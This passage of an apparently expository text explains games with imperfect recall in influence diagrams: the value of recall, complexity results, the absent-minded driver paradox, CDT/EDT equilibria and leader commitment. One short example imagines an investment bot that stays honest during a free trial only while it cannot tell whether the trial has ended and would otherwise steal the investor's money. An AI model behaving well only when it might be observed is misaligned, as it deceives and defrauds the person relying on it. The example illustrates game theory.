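Čermák and colleagues also show that a two-player game with A-loss recall has a behavioural equilibrium exactly when the refined game has one in which the player acts the same way in all the situations that forgetting will merge. In Bob's case, the refined game has an edge from B_1 to B_2. In its only equilibrium, he submits heads with probability one half and then confirms whatever he submitted. Bob cannot do this if he forgets what he submitted, so his original game has no behavioural equilibrium. The shop robot meets the condition, because with an edge from Order to Promote it would still promote exactly when stock is high, whether or not it had ordered.

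Without A-loss recall, such an equilibrium of the refined game is still sufficient but no longer necessary. For example, the pig breeder does slightly better with full records, so he cannot follow any best policy of the refined game without them. He still has a best policy among those that do not require records.

Čermák and colleagues also say that under A-loss recall, a policy that takes a best action in every information set is a best response overall. As worded, this is false for the robot with two shelves, since "B both times" meets the condition but is not the robot's best policy.

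A single player with A-loss recall can find a best policy in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game tree's size. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends this result to some games with signal loss by changing the order of the player's decisions. The paper's example starts with the roll of a die whose faces are numbered from 0. The player then calls a side of a coin twice, and wins by making the same call both times if the number is even, or different calls if it is odd. In one version, the player learns before the first call which pair the number belongs to (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), but has forgotten both the pair and the first call by the time of the second.

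Forgetting the pair is a signal loss. But the second call uses no information, so the player could make it before the informed call. The player then forgets only its own earlier call, and the game has A-loss recall. In a MAID, this reordering leaves the graph unchanged because no edge between the two calls fixes their order.

Reordering alone cannot simplify every game. Gimbert and colleagues prove that any game without absent-mindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall, but the equivalent may be exponentially larger.

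### What remembering is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player gains from perfect recall. Their value of recall is a ratio:

value of recall = (player's payoff with perfect recall) / (player's payoff without it).

Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew or did. The ratio is 729/727, or about 1.003, for the pig breeder and 1 for the shop robot.

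A lone player gains nothing from perfect recall if the game has no chance events and the player is not absent-minded. It can pick the best endpoint in the tree and follow the path there, without ever needing to act differently at two nodes it cannot tell apart. This is why a memory edge did not raise the best payoff of the robot with two shelves.

Chance events can make recall arbitrarily valuable. In one example, Dory sees which of n equally likely events has occurred and must name it twice to earn 1. By the second time, she has forgotten both the event and her first answer. She always succeeds with perfect recall but succeeds with probability at most 1/n without it, so the value of recall is n. A correlation variable would not help her, because she would have to draw it before the event occurred.

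The ratio is harder to interpret for forgetful Bob. It is undefined if we use Nash equilibrium as the standard, because the game without recall has no behavioural equilibrium. We could instead compare the payoffs he can guarantee, which are −1/2 without recall and 0 with it. Berker and colleagues require non-negative payoffs, so we must first add a constant to every payoff. Adding 1 gives a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and adding 2 gives 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33, although neither change affects how anyone should play. The difference between the two guaranteed payoffs is 1/2 whichever constant we add.

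With several players, better recall can leave everyone worse off. In another of their examples, Alice considers giving money to an investment bot, Bobble, after a free trial. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly, because an attempt to steal would probably expose it during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. If Bobble had perfect recall, it would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. Alice would foresee this and not invest, so neither would profit. Bobble is absent-minded, since it cannot tell whether it has already made the decision, whereas forgetful Bob always knows which of his two decisions he is making.

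Designers sometimes give up perfect recall on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues report that models with imperfect recall were a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Forgetting unimportant parts of the past lets a program model the present in more detail. But choosing what to forget is difficult. Berker and colleagues prove that, even for a single player, computing the value of recall is NP-hard, as is deciding which memories to restore when only a limited number can be restored.

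### How hard these games are to solve

NP is one of several complexity classes, which group problems by how much work they need as the input grows. The results for MAIDs and game trees use these:

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |
| NP | yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
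| coNP | the same, but with short proofs of "no" |
| PP | questions such as whether an event in a short random process has a probability above one half |
| Σ₂ᴾ | questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick test?" |
| NEXPTIME | like NP, but with proofs that may be exponentially long |
| PPAD | searches for a solution that a fixed-point argument guarantees to exist |

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NP^PP is NP with a checker that can get the answer to any PP problem in one step.

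Fox and colleagues classify three questions about behavioural policies in MAIDs. The last column covers graphs of bounded treewidth, which are close to trees in structure:

| Question | In general | Bounded treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent exceed a target payoff against fixed opponents? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of policies a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |
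| Does a Nash equilibrium exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | – |

The first question is hard for two reasons. Computing the expected payoff of even one policy requires calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network, which accounts for the PP, and the agent may have exponentially many policies to choose from. Bounded treewidth makes the payoff calculation fast but doesn't reduce the number of policies. If the agent has few decisions with few observations at each, only the payoff calculation remains hard, and the problem is PP-complete. Finding a best response is therefore practical mainly when both restrictions hold.

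The third question remains NEXPTIME-hard without chance nodes. Even writing down a candidate policy may take exponential space when a decision has many observations.

For game trees, Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if we allow a very small error. This holds even for zero-sum games in which one of the two players has perfect recall, as Alice does against Bob. Σ₂ᴾ is a lower class than NEXPTIME, but the input is the whole tree, which can be exponentially larger than the MAID for the same game. Without the allowance for error, the problem may be harder, partly because an equilibrium can require irrational probabilities when all the payoffs are rational. Čermák and colleagues found that this can happen even with A-loss recall. Čermák and colleagues also show that deciding whether a zero-sum game with A-loss recall has a behavioural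 equilibrium is NP-hard, although each player's best response is easy to compute.

An equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, but finding one in a MAID is PPAD-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-hard problems. A multiselves equilibrium is also hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding one to high precision in a game tree with several players is PPAD-complete. Their definition matches the one above whenever no player is absent-minded.

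## The absent-minded driver

An absent-minded agent, unlike forgetful Bob, cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). This single-player example started a dispute about whether a good plan is still good when the time comes to carry it out.

### Two junctions that look the same

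A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). The two exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

The driver has only two pure policies. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1. Under a mixed policy, he picks one of these at random before he sets off, so he cannot get more than 1 on average.

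He can do better by randomising at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). His expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3:

| Policy | First exit | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
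| Toss one coin in the bar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Toss a coin at each junction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Exit with probability 1/3 at each junction | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Both halves of Kuhn's theorem fail here. No mixed policy ever takes the driver home, so the last two policies have no mixed equivalent. The coin toss in the bar has no behavioural equivalent either. A behavioural policy never takes him home only if p = 0 or p = 1, and he would then end up in the same place every time.

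A lone agent that is not absent-minded never gains by randomising, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to John Isbell (1957). They add the converse, that an absent-minded agent does gain by randomising under some payoffs, and Fox and colleagues carry this over to MAIDs. An absent-minded agent can take two different actions in the same decision context during one course of play. If it earns 1 for that course of play and 0 for any other, a pure policy always earns 0, but a behavioural policy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes earns 1.

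The driver need not have a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that he might have a perfect mental picture of every junction and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. In Isbell's interpretation, the decision maker is an organisation whose members act at different times on the same simple instructions. The important assumption is that the driver has no external aid, such as a tally on the dashboard.

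### What the acyclic graph leaves out

Suppose we draw the drive as a MAID, with decisions D_1 and D_2 for the two junctions, an edge from each to a utility node, and no observation edges. We need two decision nodes because each node in an acyclic graph takes one value per play, and each decision node normally has its own decision rule. The driver can then continue at D_1, exit at D_2 and earn 4 every time. The missing edge from D_1 to D_2 means that he has forgotten what he did at the first junction, but he can still use a different rule at the second.

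Koller and Milch's method for converting the graph into a game tree cannot produce the absent-minded driver's tree, which has two nodes of one information set on a single path. The method puts two nodes in the same information set only if they belong to the same decision, and no path passes the same decision twice.

Fox and colleagues solve this problem in the mechanised graph by giving both decisions a single decision-rule node, Π_D, with arrows to D_1 and D_2. Each arrow stands for an independent draw from the same rule, so the driver can exit at one junction and continue at the other, but only by chance. They call an agent absent-minded if one of its decision-rule nodes points to more than one decision. An agent that has lost information between two decisions with separate rules is forgetful. The original graph can be the same in both cases.

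Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same actions and the same set of decision contexts, because one table of probabilities has to cover both. The driver's two decisions meet these conditions, since he can exit or continue at either junction and observes nothing at either. Forgetful Bob's two decisions also meet them, but he has a separate rule for each. The modeller therefore also has to know whether the agent can tell the decisions apart.

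The graph has another peculiarity, which is that D_2 takes a value even if the driver has already left the highway. The payoffs must therefore ignore D_2 in that case:

| | Exit at D_2 | Continue at D_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit at D_1 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue at D_1 | 4 | 1 |

D_2 occurs in every play of the graph, whereas the driver reaches the second junction only if he continued at the first. This difference does not affect the expected payoff, but it could mislead someone who used the graph to work out where the driver is. We could represent it by letting both decisions observe whether he is still on the highway, as he always is at D_1. Both decisions would then have the same two contexts, and he still could not tell the junctions apart.

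A shared rule also explains why the definition of sufficient recall excludes absent-minded agents. The driver has only one decision-rule node, so no cycle can form among his rules. Without the exclusion, the definition would cover both him and the player in the next example, where it would wrongly imply that a behavioural equilibrium exists.

### Absent-minded Bob

Fox and colleagues use another variant of matching pennies to show that absent-mindedness can rule out a behavioural equilibrium. Bob's coin starts heads up, and he can keep it that way or turn it over. When he sees heads, he cannot remember whether he has already made his move, so he may decide twice. If he keeps heads the first time and turns the coin over the second time, he pays Alice 2. Otherwise, Alice wins 1 from Bob if her coin matches the final side of his and loses 1 to him if it does not.

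If Bob keeps heads with probability k whenever he decides, his coin ends as heads with probability k² and as tails, without a penalty, with probability 1 − k. He pays the penalty with probability k(1 − k). There are three cases:

- If k² is greater than 1 − k, Alice's only best response is heads. Bob's only best response to heads is always to turn the coin, so that k = 0, which contradicts the assumption.
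- If k² is less than 1 − k, Alice's only best response is tails. Bob should then always keep heads, so that k = 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If k² = 1 − k, then k is about 0.618 and Alice is indifferent. Bob's wins and losses cancel on average, but the penalty costs him 2 × 0.236 ≈ 0.47 per game. One of his two pure policies would give him at least 0.

Fox and colleagues describe the game with a penalty of 2, but their appendix uses 1 in the proof and 10 in an illustration. The appendix also counts turning the coin and then keeping it as a forfeit. The conclusion holds for any positive penalty under either set of rules.

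Bob can restore an equilibrium by tossing a coin before play to choose between "always keep" and "always turn". Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies even for absent-minded agents, but only in the sense that no agent can gain by switching to another mixed policy. For the driver, "always continue" is such an equilibrium, although he could raise his payoff from 1 to 4/3 by randomising at each junction. If agents can choose any behavioural mixture, an equilibrium still exists because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. In that equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to a behavioural policy.

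### Where the driver thinks he is

In the bar, the driver decides to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction. When he later reaches a junction, how likely is it to be the first?

Over many trips, he reaches the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. Three of every five junctions he reaches are first junctions, so he should believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt this rule, which counts visits to junctions, but they also consider one that counts trips. Under that rule, he divides the probability of each kind of trip equally among the junctions he reaches on it. A third of his trips end at the first exit, and he reaches both junctions on the rest, so he would believe with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 that he is at the first.

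Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view on which rule is right, but they show that counting trips can lose money. Suppose a fair coin sends a driver down a road with one junction or a road with two, and he always continues. At every junction, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the short road and costs $1 if he is on the long one. If he counts trips, he thinks the roads are equally likely and accepts every time. He gains $1.10 on the short road but loses $2 on the long one, an average loss of 45 cents per trip. If he counted visits, he would give the short road a probability of 1/3 and refuse.

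Counting visits has an odd consequence of its own. In the bar, the driver values the trip at 4/3. At a junction he values it at

3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5,

because if he is at the second junction his plan yields 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. He knew that he would reach a junction, so he has learned nothing surprising, yet he would now refuse an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip. The two figures are averages of different things. The first gives each trip the same weight, while the second counts a trip twice if it passes both junctions, and those are the trips that can pay something.

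*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) uses a lottery ticket to show that a similar shift can be sensible. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the journey ends at C. The journey ends at the first intersection with probability 1/2 and otherwise goes on to a second, from which it reaches C half the time. At the start, the probability of reaching C is 1/4, so a ticket is worth $25 and the passenger should refuse it. But if he can buy a ticket at each intersection without knowing which one it is, he should buy every time. He then gains $5 per journey on average, because he holds two tickets whenever the journey ends at C, but only one when it ends at the first intersection.

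### Changing the plan on the road

The dispute is about whether the driver should keep to his plan. Suppose that at a junction he considers a new probability q of continuing, to be used now and at any later junction. If he believes with probability α that he is at the first junction, he expects

α(4q − 3q²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3q).

With α = 3/5, this is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 9/5. Keeping q = 2/3 gives 8/5. In the bar he planned to exit with probability 1/3, but he now wants to exit with probability 2/3.

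If he did this on every trip, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1. His beliefs would also have to change, because he would reach the second junction less often, and the new beliefs would call for yet another plan:

| Probability of continuing | Belief in being at the first junction | Revised probability | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
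| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1.25 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

Further revisions approach 4/9, the only probability he would not want to revise. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore call exiting with probability 5/9 the only time-consistent policy, although it earns less than the plan he made at the bar. They find the same conflict if he cannot randomise. He plans always to continue, but when he reaches a junction he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth 2 and continuing only 1.

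Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the junction where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other as fixed. Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction:

| Action now | If at the first junction (3/5) | If at the second junction (2/5) | Expected payoff |
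|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Both actions give 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In general, if he would continue with probability p at the other junction, exiting now is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal only at p = 2/3, so he would have a reason to depart from a plan with any other probability.

The best plan must pass this test. If p_1 and p_2 are the probabilities of continuing at the two junctions, the expected payoff is p_1(4 − 3p_2). It changes at the rate 4 − 3p_2 as p_1 increases, and at the rate −3p_1 as p_2 increases. When both probabilities equal p, these rates add up to 4 − 6p, the rate at which the payoff changes when the driver adjusts his plan in the bar. At the best plan the sum is zero, so a driver who does not know which of the two probabilities he is changing gains nothing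 by changing one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an optimal behavioural policy always passes this test.

### What a change of mind changes

The different answers come from different assumptions about which choices the driver can alter when he reconsiders:

| What he takes himself to be changing | Probability of exiting that he would keep |
|---|---|
| his action at this junction only | 1/3 |
| his rule at this junction and any later one | 5/9 |
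| his rule at both junctions, even one he has already passed | 1/3 |

In the mechanised graph, changing one action corresponds to intervening on a single decision node, and changing the rule everywhere corresponds to choosing a new value for Π_D. The assumption that leads to the conflict corresponds to neither, because under it the driver would change both decisions if he is at the first junction but only D_2 if he is at the second.

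In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein reply to several other proposals, including Joseph Halpern's suggestion that the driver reconsiders only the first time he reaches a junction. The driver would then be certain that he is at the first junction, and his best plan from there would be the one he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reconsiders and decides to keep his plan has no reason to rule out being at the second junction.

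Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a well-formulated decision problem never has two nodes of one information set on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first and who take each other's behaviour as given. We can draw this version as an ordinary MAID with a chance node for the order and a separate rule for each agent. Its only symmetric equilibrium is to exit with probability 1/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. The expected payoff is then 2, because half the time the agent that continues comes first and the other then takes the exit home. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the driver cannot achieve this payoff, so the two-agent game is not quite the same problem.

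Piccione and Rubinstein also object that Aumann and colleagues give no compelling reason to treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances may recur. They imagine a program that computes the driver's rational policy and lets him choose at each junction whether to follow it or switch, from then on, to a given probability of continuing. If the computed policy is the plan he made at the bar, and he assumes that he accepted it at any earlier junction, he should sometimes switch.

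That assumption is hard to maintain if he would choose the replacement. He would then have done so at the first junction, and the program would not prompt him again at the second. If prompted, he could therefore infer that he is at the first junction, where a continuation probability of 1/3 is worse than 2/3. The calculation that favours 1/3 is correct only if the chance to revise is rare. Suppose the driver has a one-in-a-million chance at each junction to set a new rule for the rest of the trip. He almost certainly followed the old rule until then, so that rule determines how often he reaches the second junction. When he gets the chance, he should switch to 1/3, and he could have decided this in the bar.

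All parties agree on which plan is best when the driver chooses in the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say the normative rule is to commit to that plan. In their reply, they say they are still confused about the resolution, and that such a problem allows several reasonable analyses unless the model specifies when and how a player can revise its plan.

### Equilibria with absent-minded players

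Tewolde and colleagues turn two of these assumptions into definitions of equilibrium for games with several players. Both are versions of the multiselves equilibrium from the previous section, in which a player considers changing what it does in only one information set at a time:

- In a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, the player considers changing its action on one visit to the information set. It takes its behaviour on other visits as fixed, as Aumann and colleagues propose.
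- In an EDT equilibrium, named after evidential decision theory, the player treats a change now as evidence that it makes the same change on every visit, past and future.

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Without absent-mindedness, the EDT and CDT multiselves equilibria are the same, because a player never visits the same information set twice.

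A CDT equilibrium can earn much less than the best policy. Tewolde and colleagues consider a driver with three junctions who earns 6 for exiting at the third and 0 otherwise. If he always exits, he earns 0. Continuing just once would not help, because he would then exit at the second junction, so "always exit" is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because exiting with probability 1/2 at every junction would earn him 6 × 1/8 = 0.75 on average. His best policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at every junction, which earns 8/9 on average.

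A CDT equilibrium always exists, but an EDT equilibrium may not exist when there are several players. In absent-minded Bob's game, each player has only one information set, so any EDT equilibrium would also be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. The game does have a CDT equilibrium in which Bob always turns his coin and Alice always shows tails. Bob loses 1 every time. If he kept heads once, he would turn the coin at his next decision and lose 2 instead. He would win if he kept heads both times, but a CDT equilibrium only requires that he can't gain by changing one decision while the other stays the same.

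### The cost of using a rule twice

Absent-mindedness makes it harder to find a good policy because the expected payoff can include a probability multiplied by itself. Forgetful Bob's payoff is linear in each of his two probabilities, but the driver's contains p², and with three junctions it would contain p³. Tewolde and colleagues show that for any polynomial, one can build a game with imperfect recall whose expected payoff is that polynomial. Finding a player's best policy can therefore be as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over a set of probabilities.

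If no error is allowed, deciding whether a lone player can reach a target payoff is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ contains NP. If we allow a very small error, the results for game trees are:

| Solution | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete to decide whether a target is reachable | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether one exists |
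| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete to find | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether one exists |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete to find | PPAD-complete to find |

PLS is the class of search problems whose goal is a solution that no single step from a given list can improve. The PLS result assumes a fixed limit on the number of actions at each decision. CLS contains the problems in both PLS and PPAD, so a CDT equilibrium is probably easier to find than an EDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this difference in difficulty makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The three-junction example is a reason for caution, because the equilibrium that is easier to find may be one in which the driver never gets home.

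Deciding whether a lone absent-minded player can reach a target is NP-hard, even if there are no chance events and only one information set, which no path visits more than twice.

An absent-minded player can replace a fair coin toss. Suppose a player acts twice under the same rule, choosing a or b each time. The sequences "a, b" and "b, a" lead to different continuations of the game, both with positive payoffs, while repeating an action ends the game with a payoff of zero. If the player chooses a with probability p each time, each continuation has probability p(1 − p), so the two are equally likely whatever p is. The player maximises this probability by choosing p = 1/2.

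More recent papers differ in whether they cover absent-mindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that games are "timeable", meaning roughly that players always know how many actions have occurred. This excludes the absent-minded driver, who would then know which junction he was at. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) provides algorithms and benchmarks for single-player problems, including absent-minded ones. Forgetting is a fixed part of the problems it studies, even when it makes them hard, whereas designers of poker programs can choose a harmless kind of forgetting.

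### Memoryless policies in Markov games

Shared rules are common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Researchers often model its environment as a Markov game. In each round, every agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The state and the actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state, in the same way in every round. Under a stationary memoryless policy, the probabilities of an agent's actions depend only on the current state, so the agent uses the same rule in every round.

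An agent with such a policy is absent-minded by Fox and colleagues' definition, because one decision-rule node points to its decisions in every round. These decisions can share a rule because the actions and possible states are always the same. They add that Markov games with infinitely many rounds may have no equilibrium in such policies. They attribute this to absent-mindedness, on the grounds that an equilibrium is guaranteed if agents can use a different rule in each round.

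This is not true of discounted Markov games, the kind reinforcement learning most often uses, in which a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by δ^t for some δ below 1. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary memoryless policies. No agent can gain by deviating from this equilibrium, even to a policy that uses the round number or the whole history.

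Sharing a rule does no harm in these games because the state contains everything that matters for the future. If the other agents use stationary policies, an agent in a given state faces the same problem in every round, so the same actions are best each time. Any mixture of best actions is also best, so the set of best responses is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. This convexity fails for both versions of Bob. The driver cannot see the state, but if he could tell the junctions apart, a stationary policy would take him home every time.

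A shared rule can lower an agent's expected payoff if the number of rounds is fixed and the agent cannot see which round it is in. Suppose an unemployed worker has two rounds. In each, he can do an odd job for 1 or search for work. A search pays nothing in that round, but half the time it succeeds and he earns 10 in the next round. He should search in the first round and do an odd job in the second if he is still unemployed, for an expected payoff of 5.5. With one rule for both rounds, the best he can do is always search, for an expected payoff of 5. Adding the round number to the state would remove the loss.

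Without discounting, an infinite game may have no equilibrium even if no player is absent-minded. Fox and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Luca de Alfaro and Rupak Majumdar on games in which players win or lose according to the pattern of an infinite play. In a simple example of such a game, a child hides behind a wall from an opponent with one snowball. In each round, the child stays or runs home, and the opponent throws or waits. The child loses if he runs as the opponent throws, or if he stays forever while the opponent waits. Otherwise he wins, either by getting home or because the opponent has wasted the snowball.

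If the child runs with a small probability ε in each round, he wins with probability at least 1 − ε. He can make ε as small as he likes, so he would have to win with probability 1 in any equilibrium. But if he might run in some round, the opponent can throw in the first such round and sometimes hit him, and if he never runs, the opponent can wait forever. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if both players remember everything and use a different rule in every round.

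## A leader, a follower and what the follower sees

A missing edge between two decisions of the same agent can stand for forgetting. Between decisions of different agents, it determines who can respond to whom, and so whether there is any advantage in moving first. One payoff table is enough to show this. A leader chooses Up or Down and a follower chooses Left or Right. The leader's payoff comes first:

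| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The follower's best reply is Left if the leader plays Up and Right if she plays Down. The leader wants him to play Right, which adds 2 to her payoff whatever she does. Up gives her 1 more than Down whatever he does.

The graph has two decision nodes, Lead and Follow, and each has edges to both players' utility nodes. These edges are the same in all four versions of the game below, which differ in what the follower observes.

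### An unseen action and a seen one

The first graph has no edge between the two decisions. The leader plays Up because it is better for her whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players would accept Down and Right, which gives her 3 and him 1, but if he played Right, she would switch to Up and get 4.

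The second graph has an observation edge from Lead to Follow, which gives the follower two decision contexts. His best rule is to play Left after Up and Right after Down. The leader now gets 2 from Up and 3 from Down, so she plays Down. Up is still better against any fixed reply, but his reply now varies with her action. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg.

The leader's payoff of 3 depends on the follower choosing his best response in both contexts. The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the follower plays Left whatever he sees and the leader plays Up. This equilibrium relies on a non-credible threat, like Alice's refusal of every taxi offer, so it is not subgame perfect.

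The direction of the edge matters. If it ran from Follow to Lead, the leader would see the follower's action and play Up whichever action he chose. He would therefore play Left, and she would get 2 again.

Being seen can also be a disadvantage. If Bob could see Alice's coin in ordinary matching pennies, he would always show the other side, and her expected payoff would fall from 0 to −1.

### Committing to a rule

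Suppose now that the follower knows the leader's decision rule but not the action it produces. She might leave the choice to a machine whose program he can read, and the machine might pick Up or Down at random out of his sight. If it picks Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right. The leader expects

- 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if he plays Left,
- 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p if he plays Right.

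The leader wants p to be as high as possible without making the follower choose Left, which he prefers once p exceeds 1/2. At p = 1/2, she gets 3.5 and he gets 0.5, half of what he gets in the first two games.

At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and if he chose Left the leader would get only 1.5. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* calls a solution optimistic if followers break ties in the leader's favour and pessimistic if they break them against her. The difference matters little here, because a program with p = 0.49 makes Right strictly better for him and gives her 3.49. If she can choose any p, he must break the tie in her favour in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Otherwise she could always gain by moving p a little closer to 1/2, and no commitment would be best. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that in general the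 leader's possible payoffs form an interval, which is a single value unless the payoffs contain exact coincidences.

Their later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), proves that committing to a rule is at least as good for the leader as the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. If the follower breaks ties in her favour, she can do at least this well by committing to the rule she would use in her favourite Nash equilibrium, because the follower's equilibrium rule is one of his best replies to it. Committing to an action can leave her worse off. In matching pennies, Alice loses every time if Bob sees her coin, but she is no worse off if he knows only that she will toss it fairly.

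A best commitment against one follower is easy to compute. For each of the follower's actions, one finds the leader's favorite among the rules that make that action a best reply, then picks the best of these. In this game, Left is a best reply when p is at least 1/2 and gives her at most 2, at p = 1. Right is a best reply when p is at most 1/2 and gives her at most 3.5. The problem is much harder with two followers who play a Nash equilibrium between themselves. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even a polynomial factor of the best commitment.

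### Why the plain edge does not carry the rule

In the second graph, the follower sees the leader's action. If she tosses the same fair coin there, he plays Left after Up, which gives her 2, and Right after Down, which gives her 3. Her average is 2.5, which is 1 less than with the hidden coin toss. If she plays Up with probability p, she averages 3 − p, so any randomising gives her less than the 3 she gets by always playing Down.

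The edge from Lead shows the follower which action the leader chose, but not the probabilities with which she chose it. Letting him read her program as well would not help her, because once he has seen the action, the probabilities don't affect his reply. The half-and-half commitment is worth 3.5 only when he has to give the same reply to both actions.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses the same table, except that the follower gets 2 instead of 1 from Down and Right. A half-and-half commitment again gives the leader 3.5, but the follower now prefers Right, because he expects 1 from it and 0.5 from Left. The leader can therefore raise p to 2/3 before he becomes indifferent, which gives her about 3.67.

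### Two ways to draw a commitment

We can draw the third game by making the commitment an earlier move. We add a decision node for the leader, called Rule, whose values are the programs she can install. Rule has edges to Lead and Follow, and there is no edge from Lead to Follow. Lead becomes a chance node whose probabilities depend on the program.

This last change makes the commitment binding. If Lead were still a decision node, the leader could announce "half-and-half" and then play Up, which is better for her against either reply. The follower would foresee this and play Left, so the leader would get 2 again, whatever she had announced.

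The nodes in a MAID usually have finitely many values, so in practice the values of Rule would be a list of programs, perhaps with p rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A leader who feared an unfavourable tie would then pick p = 0.49.

The other way leaves the original nodes alone and works on the mechanised graph. We set the decision-rule node Π_Lead to the rule in question and delete any arrows into it, because the leader no longer chooses that rule in response to anything. The follower then chooses his own rule, knowing hers. Hammond and colleagues call this a pre-policy intervention, meaning that the agents learn of the change before they choose their policies. In a post-policy intervention, the agents choose their policies for the original game, and the change comes as a surprise to them. Applied to the first graph, the two kinds give the leader different payoffs:

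| What the leader's rule becomes | Follower knows (pre-policy) | Follower does not know (post-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Down | 3 | 1 |
| Up or Down with equal probability | 3.5 if the tie goes her way | 1.5 |

Secretly committing to Down is worse for the leader than not committing, because the follower still plays Left, the best reply to Up. Mishra and colleagues say the leader gets 2 from this secret commitment, but that seems to be a slip, since in their table, as in this one, she gets 1 when she plays Down and the follower plays Left.

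Hammond and colleagues point out that the two kinds of intervention differ in what the agents know, not in when anything happens. In the second graph, for example, the follower's best rule does not depend on the leader's, so it makes no difference whether he hears of a change to her rule in advance, and half-and-half gives her 2.5 either way.

The two drawings also differ in how a modeller finds the best commitment. With a Rule node, choosing a commitment is part of the game, so solving the game finds the best one. An intervention gives the value of only one commitment, so the modeller must compare many.

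### Interventions in the hiring game

The answer to a question about an intervention may be a set of values, because a game can have several equilibria. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the hiring game from the first section. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. Half of all workers are hard-working.

Suppose a lottery sends half of the workers to university, and the firm knows this. A degree is then unrelated to temperament, so the firm hires everybody, as it did when nobody went. The average worker gets 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

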